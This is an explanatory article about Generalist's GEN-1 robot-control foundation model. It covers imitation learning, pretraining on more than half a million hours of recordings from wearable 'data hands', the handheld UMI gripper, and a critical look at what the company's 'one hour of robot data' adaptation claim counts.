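# GEN-1: its training data and its adaptation to new tasks with one hour of robot data

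## What GEN-1 is and how robots learn from demonstrations

GEN-1 is a large neural network that controls robot arms. The company Generalist released it in April 2026 for manual jobs such as folding boxes, packing phones and sorting car parts into kits. It is an embodied foundation model, which means that it learns from broad physical data before engineers adapt it to many robots and tasks. The idea comes from language models, which learn from large amounts of text before anyone gives them a particular job.

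Unlike most earlier models of its class, GEN-1 got its broad training data without using robots. People recorded more than half a million hours of it while working with wearable grippers called data hands. Robot data was added only afterwards, about one hour for each task the company demonstrated. Teaching a robot a new job has long been slow and expensive, and if an hour is generally enough, much of that expense goes away.

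### How a robot learns to fold a box

A robot that folds flat cardboard into boxes might have two arms, a camera above the table and another on each wrist. It needs a *policy*, a program that turns what it senses into its next movements. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write this as $\pi(x) = u$ in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Here $x$ is the state, which for this robot is the camera images and current joint angles, and $u$ is the action, which is where the arms and grippers should go next. The policy runs in a loop. The arms move a little, the cardboard shifts, new images arrive, and the policy computes the next movement. One attempt at the whole job is called a *rollout*.

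Factory engineers have long written such programs by hand, which works where they can arrange for each part to arrive in the same place every time. Cardboard is less regular because it bends, creases off the line and springs back. One alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries movements and receives a numerical reward for the ones that work. But someone has to design the reward, and the robot may need a very large number of attempts, which are slow on real hardware and sometimes dangerous. *Imitation learning* avoids both problems, at least at the start, because the policy learns from a record of a person demonstrating the job.

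The plainest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A demonstrator folds the box many times, and the recordings yield a long list of pairs $(x_i, u_i)$: at this moment the cameras showed this, and the arms moved there. Engineers then fit a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ to the pairs, commonly by making the mean squared error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - \pi_\theta(x_i) \rVert^2$$

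The term inside the sum is the squared distance between the recorded movement and the one the network predicts. Averaging it over recordings not used in training gives a next-action prediction error, which Generalist tracks closely. Training reduces the error through *gradient steps*, each of which changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a batch of examples.

People fold boxes in different ways, which causes problems for a network trained to minimise squared error. If half the demonstrators start with the left flap and half with the right, the network may average the two and reach for the middle, where there is no flap. Many current policies therefore learn a probability distribution over movements and sample from it. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, traces this approach through recent work. These policies also tend to choose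 a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) compared policies that choose one movement at a time with policies that choose 25 at once. On two simulated tasks, the first kind failed almost completely, even with unlimited training data. Nobody has a settled explanation for this, or can fully explain why behaviour cloning works as well as it does, which is relevant when a company reports a surprising result with it.

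The usual way to record demonstrations is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. The main advantage is that the demonstrations are recorded from the same viewpoint and with the same motors that the policy will later use. However, every recording requires a robot, an operator and a good deal of time. In its GEN-1 announcement, *Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery* (2026), Generalist argues that teleoperated demonstrations are also slower and less fluid than natural handwork, because operators cannot feel what they touch, see it poorly and have to cope with lag. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists hesitations and outright failures as further problems.

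A person could fold the same box by hand much faster, and filming it would cost almost nothing, but a video of fingers tucking in a flap contains no joint angles for a robot with two-pronged grippers. Roboticists call the particular body that a policy controls, with its arms, hands, cameras and motors, its *embodiment*. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the problem the embodiment gap, meaning the gap between models or data that many robots could share and their use on one particular robot. Data hands narrow it somewhat, since the person also works through a gripper.

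### Why each task used to need its own demonstrations

Developers of language models could start with books, web pages and code that people had already written for other reasons. Robots have no comparable source of data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) states that the useful evidence about physical work (what the robot saw, did and touched, and how it failed and recovered) does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* reports a narrower point from the roboticist Ken Goldberg, that the internet has plenty of images but hardly any paired with the action commands a robot would need.

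Open X-Embodiment is a large collection of robot recordings pooled from many laboratories. Models divide their data into small units called tokens, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language-model corpus. Teleoperation cannot easily close this gap. An operator who steered one robot for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 250 years to record half a million hours.

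Because there was so little shared data, laboratories often trained a separate policy for each task, using only demonstrations of that task. A policy for folding boxes, for example, has to learn from the same recordings what cardboard looks like under the laboratory's lighting, how the grippers respond to commands, and which flap to fold first. If the box or the robot's arms change, much of what the policy learned no longer applies. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) treats it as known that imitation learning needs many demonstrations before it can handle variations of a task.

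Errors also build on one another. Suppose the policy places the first fold three millimetres off. The cardboard now sits at an angle that appears in no demonstration, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the one after that is worse again. Gammelli and colleagues use the term covariate shift for this drift away from the situations in the training data. A standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The robot runs the policy, an expert gives the right movement for each situation it reached, and the policy is trained again with those answers added to the data. This works well, but every round takes more of the expert's time, and the process has to start over for each new task.

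An hour of data for one task is not small by academic standards. Many studies of behaviour cloning use 50 to 300 demonstrations per task, according to Park and Levine, and an hour holds around 120 folds if each takes about half a minute. The reliability that Generalist reports from that hour is unusual, though. Generalist says that earlier general-purpose models needed enormous teleoperation datasets to pass 90% success. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which Generalist published about its previous model in November 2025, the highest success rates came from models that had trained on more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

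Foundation models try to get around the problem by splitting training into two stages. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict movements across a huge range of activities, before anyone has picked a task. *Post-training* then adapts it to a specific task and robot, such as folding a particular box with a particular pair of arms. This usually means fine-tuning, in which engineers continue the training on a small set of demonstrations, though GEN-1's post-training also includes reinforcement learning. If pretraining has worked, the network has already learned a fair amount about how flaps bend and how grippers slip, so the demonstrations only have to supply what is new.

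GEN-1's pretraining data contain no robots, so both the task and the robot's body are new to the model during its short post-training. Many other robot foundation models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which start with a network already trained on images and text and then learn movement from robot data. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings.

### Generalist and its models

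Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. Florence, the chief executive, was a senior scientist at DeepMind, where he helped create RT-2, an early VLA, and PaLM-E, a model that connects language and images to robot control, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On its page *Generalist*, the investor Radical Ventures lists Zeng, a co-author of PaLM-E, as chief scientist and Barry, who came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, as chief technology officer. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026).

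Generalist has released three models under the GEN name. It released GEN-0 in November 2025, with 270,000 hours of pretraining data, and claimed that robot learning follows scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. GEN-1 followed in April 2026, probably on Thursday the 2nd. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), dated 3 April, places the announcement on the previous day, while SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) places it on the Friday. GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt some short tasks after a single example in its input, without changing its weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a pretraining run that began alongside GEN-1 and had lasted more than eight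 months. GEN-1.5 was still the company's newest model in mid-November.

Generalist reports that GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64% and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%. Those averages match the three tasks for which the company gives separate figures: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. On two tasks, GEN-1 worked about three times as fast as the previous best. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, for example, while earlier models took roughly 34. Each result needed about one hour of robot data, counting only recordings made on a robot. Generalist also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and some jobs would need a higher success rate for the robot to be useful.

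Generalist's one-hour claim covers only the results the company chose to show. Robotics & Automation News (2026) stated it slightly more broadly, describing GEN-1 as needing roughly one hour of robot-specific data "to adapt to new tasks", which sounds as if it applies to any task.

### Evidence that bears on the one-hour result

The claim that a robot reached 99% after an hour of robot data is separate from the claim that pretraining on human recordings made that hour sufficient. The second claim matters more for the future of robot learning, because it implies that more human recordings would shorten the adaptation further or extend it to harder tasks.

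Prediction-error curves are one kind of evidence about the second claim. Researchers can pretrain several copies of a model on different amounts of data, fine-tune them all on the same task and compare their errors on recordings they have not seen. The comparison takes few resources, needs no robot, and can reveal a trend regular enough to extrapolate. However, the recordings stay on the demonstrator's path, while a robot drifts off it. In simulated tasks, Park and Levine found that success was substantially higher at the end of training than at the point where the error on unseen recordings was lowest. They also tried the squared distance between recorded and generated movements, which is close to Generalist's measure. It tracked success better, but it levelled off while success kept rising. A falling error curve is therefore encouraging, but it can't be converted into a success rate.

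Robot trials measure success directly, but it takes many of them to measure it precisely. A policy with a true success rate of 97% will complete 50 rollouts without a failure about one time in five, so a perfect run of that length cannot establish a 99% success rate. Comparing GEN-0 with and without pretraining tests the effect of pretraining fairly cleanly. Comparing GEN-1 with GEN-0 is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also added more computing power, reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance and new methods for running the model, any of which could account for much of the rise from 64% to 99%.

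If pretraining supplies most of the skill, cutting the task data from an hour to a few minutes should make the robot somewhat less reliable but still able to do the task. GEN-1.5 makes it possible to test this, though with a different model and on simpler, shorter tasks than box folding. Behaviour that no one demonstrated, such as a robot regrasping a slipped part in a new way, would also point to pretraining as its source. A video can prove that this happened, but not how often it happens, and to show that the behaviour was new, someone has to search the training data for anything similar.

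All of this comes from Generalist, which chose the tasks and ran the tests. Other laboratories can test whether the pattern holds with different data and robots, and the data they need per task is also falling quickly. Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot foundation model from November 2026, averaged 95% on 50 new tasks after five demonstrations of each, less than three minutes of data (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*). Its pretraining included robot recordings, so the result is more relevant to short adaptation in general than to Generalist's method of pretraining without robot data.

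Cost figures can show how much of what a customer pays to get a robot working goes toward the hour of robot data, and deployments can show whether the 99% success rate holds in a building that Generalist did not set up.

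## How the training data were recorded and the model was built

The data hands record their own movement while people work, though Generalist has disclosed little about how. Its chief technology officer called the result "UMI-style" data in an interview recorded in April, Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026). UMI, the Universal Manipulation Interface, is a handheld gripper whose designers published its full plans in 2024, and it is the best public guide to how such recordings work.

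### How a handheld gripper records movement

The gripper designed by Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Universal Manipulation Interface* is a 3D-printed pincer with two soft fingers. A person holds it in one hand and closes it with a trigger. Its only sensor is a GoPro camera. The device weighs 780 grams. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost another $298.

A camera so close to the work captures little of the table, so the designers gave it a 155-degree fisheye lens. In a test that required a robot to set an espresso cup on its saucer with the handle facing left, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts. When the designers cropped the images to 69 degrees, it succeeded in 11. They also put two mirrors at the edges of the view, which show the object from other angles and give some sense of depth. The benefit of the mirrors is less certain. The policy succeeded in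 18 of 20 attempts without them, and 20 attempts are too few to distinguish scores that close.

Software works out the movement from the video by following fixed details of the room, such as the corner of a shelf, from frame to frame and calculating where the camera must have been. Images alone don't give the scale, because a small movement near an object looks like a large movement further away. The GoPro also stores readings from its accelerometer and gyroscope, which provide the real distances and keep the tracking going briefly when the picture blurs. Printed markers show how far apart the fingers are. In a comparison with a motion-capture system, the recovered positions were off by 6.1 millimetres on average and the angles by 3.5 degrees.

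Each moment of the recording now has an image, a gripper position and a finger opening, which is what behaviour cloning needs. But a position is always measured from somewhere, and a person's kitchen and a robot's workbench have different starting points. Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring every movement from wherever the gripper is now. If the matrix $T_t$ stands for the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$, and the policy makes its decision at time $t_0$, the action it learns to predict is

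$$A_t = T_{t_0}^{-1}\,T_t$$

An action might amount to "four centimetres forward from here, turned ten degrees". Moving the starting point from the kitchen door to the robot's base multiplies every position by the same matrix $G$, which then cancels out:

$$(G\,T_{t_0})^{-1}\,(G\,T_t) = T_{t_0}^{-1}\,T_t$$

The policy was trained on relative positions, so nobody has to measure how the kitchen's coordinates line up with the robot's. When the researchers trained it on absolute positions instead, it placed the cup correctly in only 5 of 20 attempts, probably because the two sets of coordinates were slightly misaligned.

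To run the policy, the researchers fitted a robot arm with the same fingers and put the same camera in the same place relative to them, so the robot's video looks almost identical to the person's. The person's recording has no joint angles, but the policy doesn't need them because it outputs where the gripper should go, and the arm's own controller calculates the angles.

The robot still differs from a person in timing and reach. Its images arrive late and its motors respond late, by up to hundreds of milliseconds. The researchers measured these delays, discarded movements that were already out of date and sent the rest early. Without that correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. A person can also put a gripper in places that a particular arm cannot reach, so the researchers can filter out demonstrations that the arm could not follow. When they moved the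 cup policy to a different model of arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and both failures came from joints reaching their limits.

None of the UMI policies trained on any robot data. With 250 to 305 handheld demonstrations for each task, they also folded a sweater and washed a plate, each in 14 of 20 attempts. So it was known by 2024 that policies trained on recordings of people could control a robot directly. GEN-1 extends this to one model covering a wide range of activities. The company's 99% success rates compare with 70% for UMI on its harder tasks, but GEN-1 also needed some robot data to reach them.

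Other groups have built on the design. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a handheld gripper in July for people who want to contribute to a shared collection. *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need* (2026) presents a glove version that has no electronics and relies on a single moving camera.

### Data hands and the people who wear them

Data hands, which Barry calls gloves, capture small movements and visual information, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report on the release. Generalist builds both these wearable devices and the robot's gripper to be similar, because it could not find a matching gripper on the market. The company's founding mechanical engineer, Samantha Castellanos, told Mitchell (2026) in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* that its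 gripper has a single degree of freedom, meaning that it only opens and closes. Generalist has not said which sensors the data hands carry or how accurately they track movement.

Mitchell, a venture investor, describes the UMI research as the foundation of the company. Barry's account starts earlier, with a video of the technique that Florence made around 2018 and papers that Zeng wrote on it. At that time they did not know what to do with so much data, but they later found an answer in large language models.

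Generalist spent most of its first year learning how to collect data. It built robots then only to check that a policy trained on the recordings would work on them, since it could otherwise have ended up with half a million hours of useless recordings. Finding people to wear the devices also took trial and error. Barry told Automated that the company mailed devices to people, invited others into its offices and worked with partner firms that had large workforces. Some instructions were as specific as "do your laundry", while others let the wearer choose the activity. Many people were confused by the request, and some refused. Recruiting became easier once the company had videos of robots doing things they had learned. Partners now train their own workers to use the devices.

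Some wearers receive extra money for wearing the device at their regular jobs. Others receive money just for wearing it and can do whatever they like. Much of the data comes from people's homes. Barry says the company is very open with wearers that they are training machines that may eventually do the same work, and that fewer people objected than expected. This is the company's own account, and Barry gave no pay rates. A worker whose employer hands out the devices may also find it harder to refuse than someone who receives one in the post.

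The dataset grew from 270,000 hours in early November 2025 to more than 500,000 at the start of April 2026, or about 11,000 hours a week. This fits the rate of over 10,000 a week that Generalist gave in November. 275 people wearing the devices for 40 hours a week could record that much. Since the company had built thousands of devices by then, the average device probably recorded for only a small part of the week.

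Moving the recordings was a serious problem. In November, Generalist said it had compressed dozens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If that means at least 24 petabytes for 270,000 hours, each hour took up around 90 gigabytes, which would take ten hours to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits a second. The company built its own upload machines, had dedicated internet lines laid to collection sites and used about 10,000 processor cores to prepare the data.

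The recordings come from thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The activities Generalist lists range from peeling potatoes to threading bolts. Some partners record set tasks and others record whatever people are doing, which lets the company compare the value of different mixtures of data. By July 2026 the collection also covered many other tools and about 9,000 variations on the standard gripper.

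Chi and colleagues have good evidence that recording demonstrations in varied places matters. Three people spent a combined 12 hours recording 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 locations. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 72% of attempts at two new locations, a café table and a fountain. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings never succeeded there, and the robot did not move toward the cup. Both policies used an image network already trained on a huge number of pictures, so general visual training did not make up for the lack of varied demonstrations.

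Generalist now hopes to add data from its customers. *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, which announced $400 million of new funding in June 2026, describes a cycle in which data from businesses that use Generalist's models improves the next ones. Barry was more cautious in April, saying that warehouses often have very poor internet connections and that customers usually see no reason to help train someone else's robot unless doing so quickly improves their own.

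### Wearables compared with teleoperation, simulation and video

| Source of data | Main cost | Speed of the recorded work | Variety of settings | Are the movements recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable or handheld gripper | The device and a person's time | Around half of bare-hand speed or somewhat better | Almost anywhere people work | Yes, with small tracking errors |
| Teleoperation | A robot, an operator and upkeep | Often much slower than handwork | Places where a robot can be set up | Yes, in the robot's own terms |
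| Simulation | Computing power and engineering | Can run faster than real time | Whatever engineers build | Yes, exactly, but with approximate physics |
| Ordinary video | Very little if it already exists | Full human speed | The widest | No |

The speeds for handheld grippers come from a small test by Chi and colleagues, in which one person recorded as many demonstrations as possible in 15 minutes. On the cup task, the gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperation and reached 48% of the speed of a bare hand. On the tossing task, it reached 64%, while teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. The test probably overstates the gripper's advantage over teleoperation slightly, because the operator steered the robot with a 3D mouse. It did not include a more intuitive method used in some laboratories, in which the operator directly moves a second pair of arms and the robot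 copies them.

Teleoperation still gives the most faithful data for a particular robot, since the recordings include its delays and reach and don't have to be converted. Data from wearables are somewhat less precise, but people can record them in places where nobody would install a robot.

Simulation also records every movement, and engineers can run thousands of copies at once. But someone has to build each scene, and the simulated physics has to be close enough to reality for the skill to carry over. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, the roboticist Nikita Rudin describes using real-world measurements to correct a simulator's settings. Barry singled out cables and other flexible materials as especially hard to model, and much factory and household work involves them. Generalist says that GEN-1.5's pretraining contains no simulated data.

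Ordinary video doesn't come with movement data, so researchers who use it have to supply that data. They can estimate hand positions from the images, or train a network to infer a "latent action", a code for what happened between one frame and the next. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, a personal essay, cites two models: Genie, which learned such codes from 30,000 hours of video, and DreamDojo, which used them on nearly 45,000 hours filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Robots can't carry out these codes as commands, so researchers usually have to add robot or gripper recordings later. Video can still help. When NVIDIA added human videos of unfamiliar objects to the training of its GR00T N1.5 model, success with those objects reached 55%, compared with 15% without the videos.

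These sources can be combined, and the disagreement is about which should come first. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, one of Generalist's main rivals, told Automated that other kinds of data are useful but will help more when added to a model already trained on lots of real-world data. Barry also wants physical experience as the base and agrees that video and language can be added. For Generalist, that experience comes from people wearing grippers, while Physical Intelligence relies heavily on teleoperated robots.

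### Whether robots contributed to pretraining

In its November 2025 post on GEN-0, Generalist said that thousands of "data collection devices and robots" produced its weekly output of data. Five months later, in the GEN-1 announcement, it said that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had trained without any robot data. The later statement is wrong if robots recorded any of the 270,000 hours.

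The November post was most likely describing the whole data operation, including robots that recorded examples for post-training or tested the results. That fits Barry's account of why the company built robots. Generalist also uses the word "robot" loosely. It calls the grippers it shipped to new regions "robot hands" and refers to its human recordings as a robotics dataset. The April statement is more reliable because it is more specific, mentions GEN-0 by name and appears twice in slightly different words. However, no outsider has inspected the data.

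Even a small share of robot recordings in pretraining would weaken the claim that GEN-1 is first trained on robot data during post-training. Even if the claim is exactly true, the robot's gripper resembles the one people wore, and if its wrist camera sits in a similar place, as UMI's does, much of the model's visual input will resemble its pretraining data. The arms, the motors and their delays will still be new to the model.

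### What Generalist has disclosed about the model

GEN-1 is a multimodal model, meaning it takes in more than one kind of data, and it produces movements in real time. Generalist has not published the model's size, network architecture, exact training objective or the computing power used to train it. For GEN-0, the company compared versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. It says only that GEN-1 used more data and computing power than GEN-0.

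More is known about GEN-1.5. According to Generalist, that model takes in language, video with 30 seconds of memory, readings of the robot's own position and other sensor data, and it produces movements at 100 steps a second. Its training examples were continuous stretches picked at random from recordings of homes, warehouses and factories. GEN-1 may work similarly, but the company changed the design of GEN-1.5 several times during training, so these figures may not apply to GEN-1.

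The most distinctive part of the design is what Generalist calls Harmonic Reasoning. It addresses a problem that robots have and chatbots don't, which is that objects can keep moving while the model computes, as when a cardboard flap springs back. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter issue about Generalist, describes a Physical Intelligence system called Hi Robot that splits the work between two models. One plans the next step in words and the other turns it into motor commands. Generalist uses a single model and defines Harmonic Reasoning as an interplay between "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens". This suggests that the model handles sensor readings and movements on separate schedules, so the robot can keep moving while new images come in.

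Generalist has published little beyond that short definition. It first presented Harmonic Reasoning as a way of training, then credited a new version of it with part of GEN-1's speed. *towards machines with a thousand hands*, a July 2026 post by Generalist, also describes it as one of three groups of weights, between those for sensor processing and those for actuation. Without a fuller description, other laboratories cannot test how much Harmonic Reasoning contributes.

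The company also says it invented new forms of *paged attention* to make the model respond in real time. Attention is how a model relates each new input to earlier ones. The computer stores the results of earlier calculations so it doesn't have to repeat them, and this store grows as more images arrive. Paging divides the store into small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory, as an operating system does with a program's data. This wastes less space and makes old blocks easy to reuse. Paged attention is a standard technique for serving language models, and Generalist has not explained what it changed for robots.

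One figure gives a sense of the scale of training. In November 2025, Generalist said its system could absorb 6.85 years of experience per day. That is

$$6.85 \times 365 \times 24 \approx 60{,}000 \text{ hours of recordings per day}$$

At that rate, one pass through 500,000 hours takes a little over eight days, compared with the months people spent recording the data. The 11,000 hours of new recordings made in a week take less than four and a half hours. The actual run may have been much longer, because developers can go through the same data several times, and the rate may have changed by the time GEN-1 was trained.

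### Training from scratch or starting from a vision-language model

Roughly 99% of GEN-1's parameters started from random values, whereas a VLA starts from a trained vision-language model. Researchers brought vision-language training into robotics largely because they had so little robotics data. In a post published soon after GEN-1's release, Florence calls it a "crutch" that a company with half a million hours of data doesn't need (Generalist, 2026). Because Generalist built the whole model, it can also change any part of it without working around decisions that someone else made for another purpose.

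Barry also argues that a network of a given size can hold only so much, and that for handling objects, what it learns about friction and contact is more useful than what it could learn from Wikipedia. That seems reasonable for a small network that has to run quickly, but it is less obvious for a large one, where knowledge of language and images might take up little of the capacity needed for movement.

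According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Physical Intelligence instead starts with open vision-language models from Google, because it considers web data valuable and much easier to scale and because the approach is already working. Such a model can recognize a laundry basket or a recycling symbol before it is trained on any robot recordings. The newsletter notes that one of the company's models folded varied laundry in an unfamiliar home, and rates that model above GEN-1 at handling novelty. The drawback is that a vision-language model cannot produce movements, so engineers have to add that ability.

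An experiment by Chi and colleagues shows why a laboratory with little data might want to use a network with prior training. Their dish-washing policy succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with an image network that had already been trained on pictures and captions. With an image network trained from scratch on the same 258 demonstrations, it failed all 10 attempts and didn't respond to the positions of the plate and sponge. The two networks also had different designs, so prior training may not explain the whole gap. The result is consistent with Florence's argument that prior training stops being necessary at a far larger scale, but it doesn't show where that happens.

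Generalist has also kept some of the head start. Barry told Automated that the company once tried removing the remaining 1% and the model got worse. The company had much less data then and has not repeated the test, but Barry suspects that the model could now do without the 1%. Neither Barry nor Florence has said what it consists of. It could matter more than its size suggests, because 1% of a model with 7 billion parameters would be 70 million, enough for a complete image-recognition network.

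A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same recordings, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from random weights. Generalist has not published such a test. The one-hour results are not a substitute, because a robot that has been shown how to fold one kind of box needs very little general knowledge to do it again, much less than it would need to find the clean towels in an unfamiliar house.

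## What the one hour of robot data includes

Generalist's one-hour figure counts only the recordings it made on a robot. The company had also spent months collecting pretraining data, and it probably recorded people doing each job. It has described this work only in outline for the six jobs in the April announcement. There is a much fuller account of a later project, in which its engineers taught GEN-1 to use a vegetable peeler, a tape dispenser, a power screwdriver and other tools.

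### From a person's recordings to a working robot

Generalist engineer Samantha Castellanos described the steps to Mitchell in August 2026. The company first recorded people doing each job with the tool, which took from two hours for the peeler to 80 hours for the longest job. All of these recordings came from Generalist's offices in Boston and California, so the company didn't need its worldwide network of wearers.

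Engineers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the recordings. In its simplest form, each gradient step is

$$W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta\,\nabla L(W_k)$$

Here $W_k$ is all the weights after $k$ steps, $L$ is the error on a batch of examples, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Pretraining also uses gradient steps. Adaptation differs in its data, which show the job the robot has to do.

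At this point the policy had learned the task from people but had never controlled a robot. The engineers ran it on a robot and collected data during those runs, usually between four and about 80 minutes' worth. Training on this data produced the finished policy.

An advantage of running the human-trained policy, rather than recording fresh demonstrations by teleoperation, is that the policy encounters the situations it will meet on that arm, with that arm's delays and small errors. DAgger is based on the same idea. Castellanos didn't say whether anyone corrected the robot, as the expert does in DAgger, or took over from it. She did say that she collected "perfect episodes" for the tape dispenser, which suggests that she kept the attempts that went well and discarded the others. If so, the policy was partly learning to imitate its own best attempts.

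The recordings need careful selection because behaviour cloning copies mistakes as readily as skill. People often miss an object and grasp again without thinking about it. Barry told Automated that some of the company's robots learned from such recordings to miss every time before picking the object up. Training doesn't distinguish an accidental miss from a successful grasp, and copying either one lowers the prediction error. Barry doesn't want to throw away a whole dataset over a few bad moments, so the company is working on ways to steer the model away from them.

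Reinforcement learning can supply the missing information, since it scores what the robot did. Generalist lists it among the methods behind GEN-1 as "learning from experience", along with "multimodal human guidance", which it doesn't explain. In a job advert for a post-training researcher, Generalist also mentions steering, human feedback and validation on robots. Castellanos mentioned neither reinforcement learning nor human guidance, so the tool project may not have used either. The April results did depend on reinforcement learning, at least for speed. Generalist says that its models learned from experience to reach those speeds, and that GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the job.

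Physical Intelligence has been more open than Generalist about how this stage can work, though Generalist may do something quite different. It says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Its method, Recap, adds corrections from a person and practice by the robot. A separate network estimates how well an attempt is going, and each movement gets a score, called its advantage, which is positive if the movement turns out better than expected. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled with its advantage, and engineers then run it with the label set to "good". This lets the robot learn from a missed grasp without repeating it.

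The choice of pretraining data also seems to affect which kind of post-training suits a model. In Generalist's GEN-0 experiments, models that predicted the recorded movements closely tended to do better with fine-tuning on examples. Other models had larger errors because they spread their predictions over several plausible movements. Generalist suggests that this variety can help reinforcement learning, presumably because training can only reward movements that the robot tries.

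### Four budgets

Adapting GEN-1 to a job therefore draws on four budgets, and a company can keep one of them small by spending more on another.

| Budget | What it counts | The six jobs shown in April | The tools shown in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining hours | Recordings of people doing all sorts of work | More than 500,000 | More than 500,000, with many more kinds of tool |
| Task-specific human hours | Recordings of people doing the job in question | Not published | 2 to 80 per job |
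| Robot hours | Recordings made on a robot | About 1 per job | 4 to 80 minutes per job |
| Gradient steps | Updates of the model's weights during adaptation | Not published | Not published |

The one-hour figure belongs only in the row for robot hours. The figures for July can't fill in the blanks for April because the two projects differed. Generalist published the tool project in July, and Castellanos gave her figures in August. By then the pretraining data covered many unusual hands, so the engineers may have started from a different version of the model. The tool project was meant to show that GEN-1 could work with many kinds of hand, while in April the company wanted robots that could repeat one job hundreds of times. The April jobs may have needed more human recordings than the tools did, or fewer, or none.

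Generalist's wording supports treating human and robot recordings separately. In the GEN-1 announcement, Generalist says that in some tests the model matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. It separately adds that each result took about one hour of robot data. The one-tenth figure doesn't help much to estimate the total, because GEN-0's robot trials used either 5.6 hours of task-specific data or more than 550. A tenth could therefore be 34 minutes or more than 55 hours.

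In the post that followed GEN-1's release, Florence uses X for the small amount of robot data that a laboratory may collect for a particular task. He plans for Generalist to keep lowering X while improving performance. He says that a success rate of at least 99% from roughly an hour of robot data, achieved broadly, would be a milestone with wide commercial value. Because X counts only robot data, replacing ten minutes of robot recordings with ten hours of human recordings counts as progress by this measure.

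That can be a reasonable way to count, because an hour of robot data ties up a robot, while many people can record at once with cheap devices. For a company that already owns thousands of these devices, the human hours may be a minor expense. But 80 hours is two working weeks for one person, so a factory manager who hears "one hour" and plans for an afternoon's work could badly underestimate the time needed.

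The line between pretraining and task-specific data is not very sharp either. Generalist has asked some wearers to do their laundry, so GEN-1 was probably pretrained on recordings of many T-shirts before it was trained to fold them with a robot. For its GEN-0 comparisons, the company used pretraining and post-training recordings that didn't overlap and were made by different people in entirely different environments, but the same activity could still appear in both sets. Generalist says that both the task and the robot are new to GEN-1 at adaptation. The claim about the robot follows from the lack of robot data in pretraining, but it is safer to take "the task" to mean a particular job with particular objects.

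### Whether the robot's practice counts towards the hour

Generalist has not said whether the hour includes reinforcement-learning rollouts. Neither its GEN-1 post nor its newest research post, the announcement of GEN-1.5, gives a number of practice attempts.

Generalist says that it built each result with only about one hour of robot data. Taken literally, that hour includes any rollouts the model learned from, because they are recorded on a robot. The robot would then have had very little practice. At GEN-1's final speed of 12.1 seconds per box, it could fold just under 300 boxes in an hour if no time went to clearing away the finished ones. At 15.5 seconds per phone, it could pack about 230. Any demonstrations recorded on the robot would also count toward the hour. A few hundred attempts might be enough to improve a policy that already mostly works, but they would be far too few to learn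 such a job from nothing.

Generalist may instead use "robot data" to mean only demonstrations, and count practice separately as part of training. The robot could then have folded thousands of boxes before the company measured its success rate, and someone would have had to supply flat cardboard and deal with failures throughout. This would make the one-hour figure much less impressive, because the figure is meant to show how little robot time the model needs. I think the literal reading, in which the hour includes any practice, is somewhat more likely, but the company could settle the question by saying which it meant.

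Testing also takes robot time. Folding 200 boxes in a row at 12.1 seconds each takes about 40 minutes, and the run with car parts lasted more than an hour. These runs aren't training data unless engineers later train on them, but a customer would need similar runs before trusting a robot with real work.

### The tape dispenser and the screwdriver

Castellanos used the least robot data for the tape dispenser. She collected about 50 perfect episodes, totaling four minutes, and the finished policy could use the dispenser up to ten times in a row. The episodes averaged nearly five seconds, but taping itself takes only about a second, so each episode probably included some reaching and repositioning.

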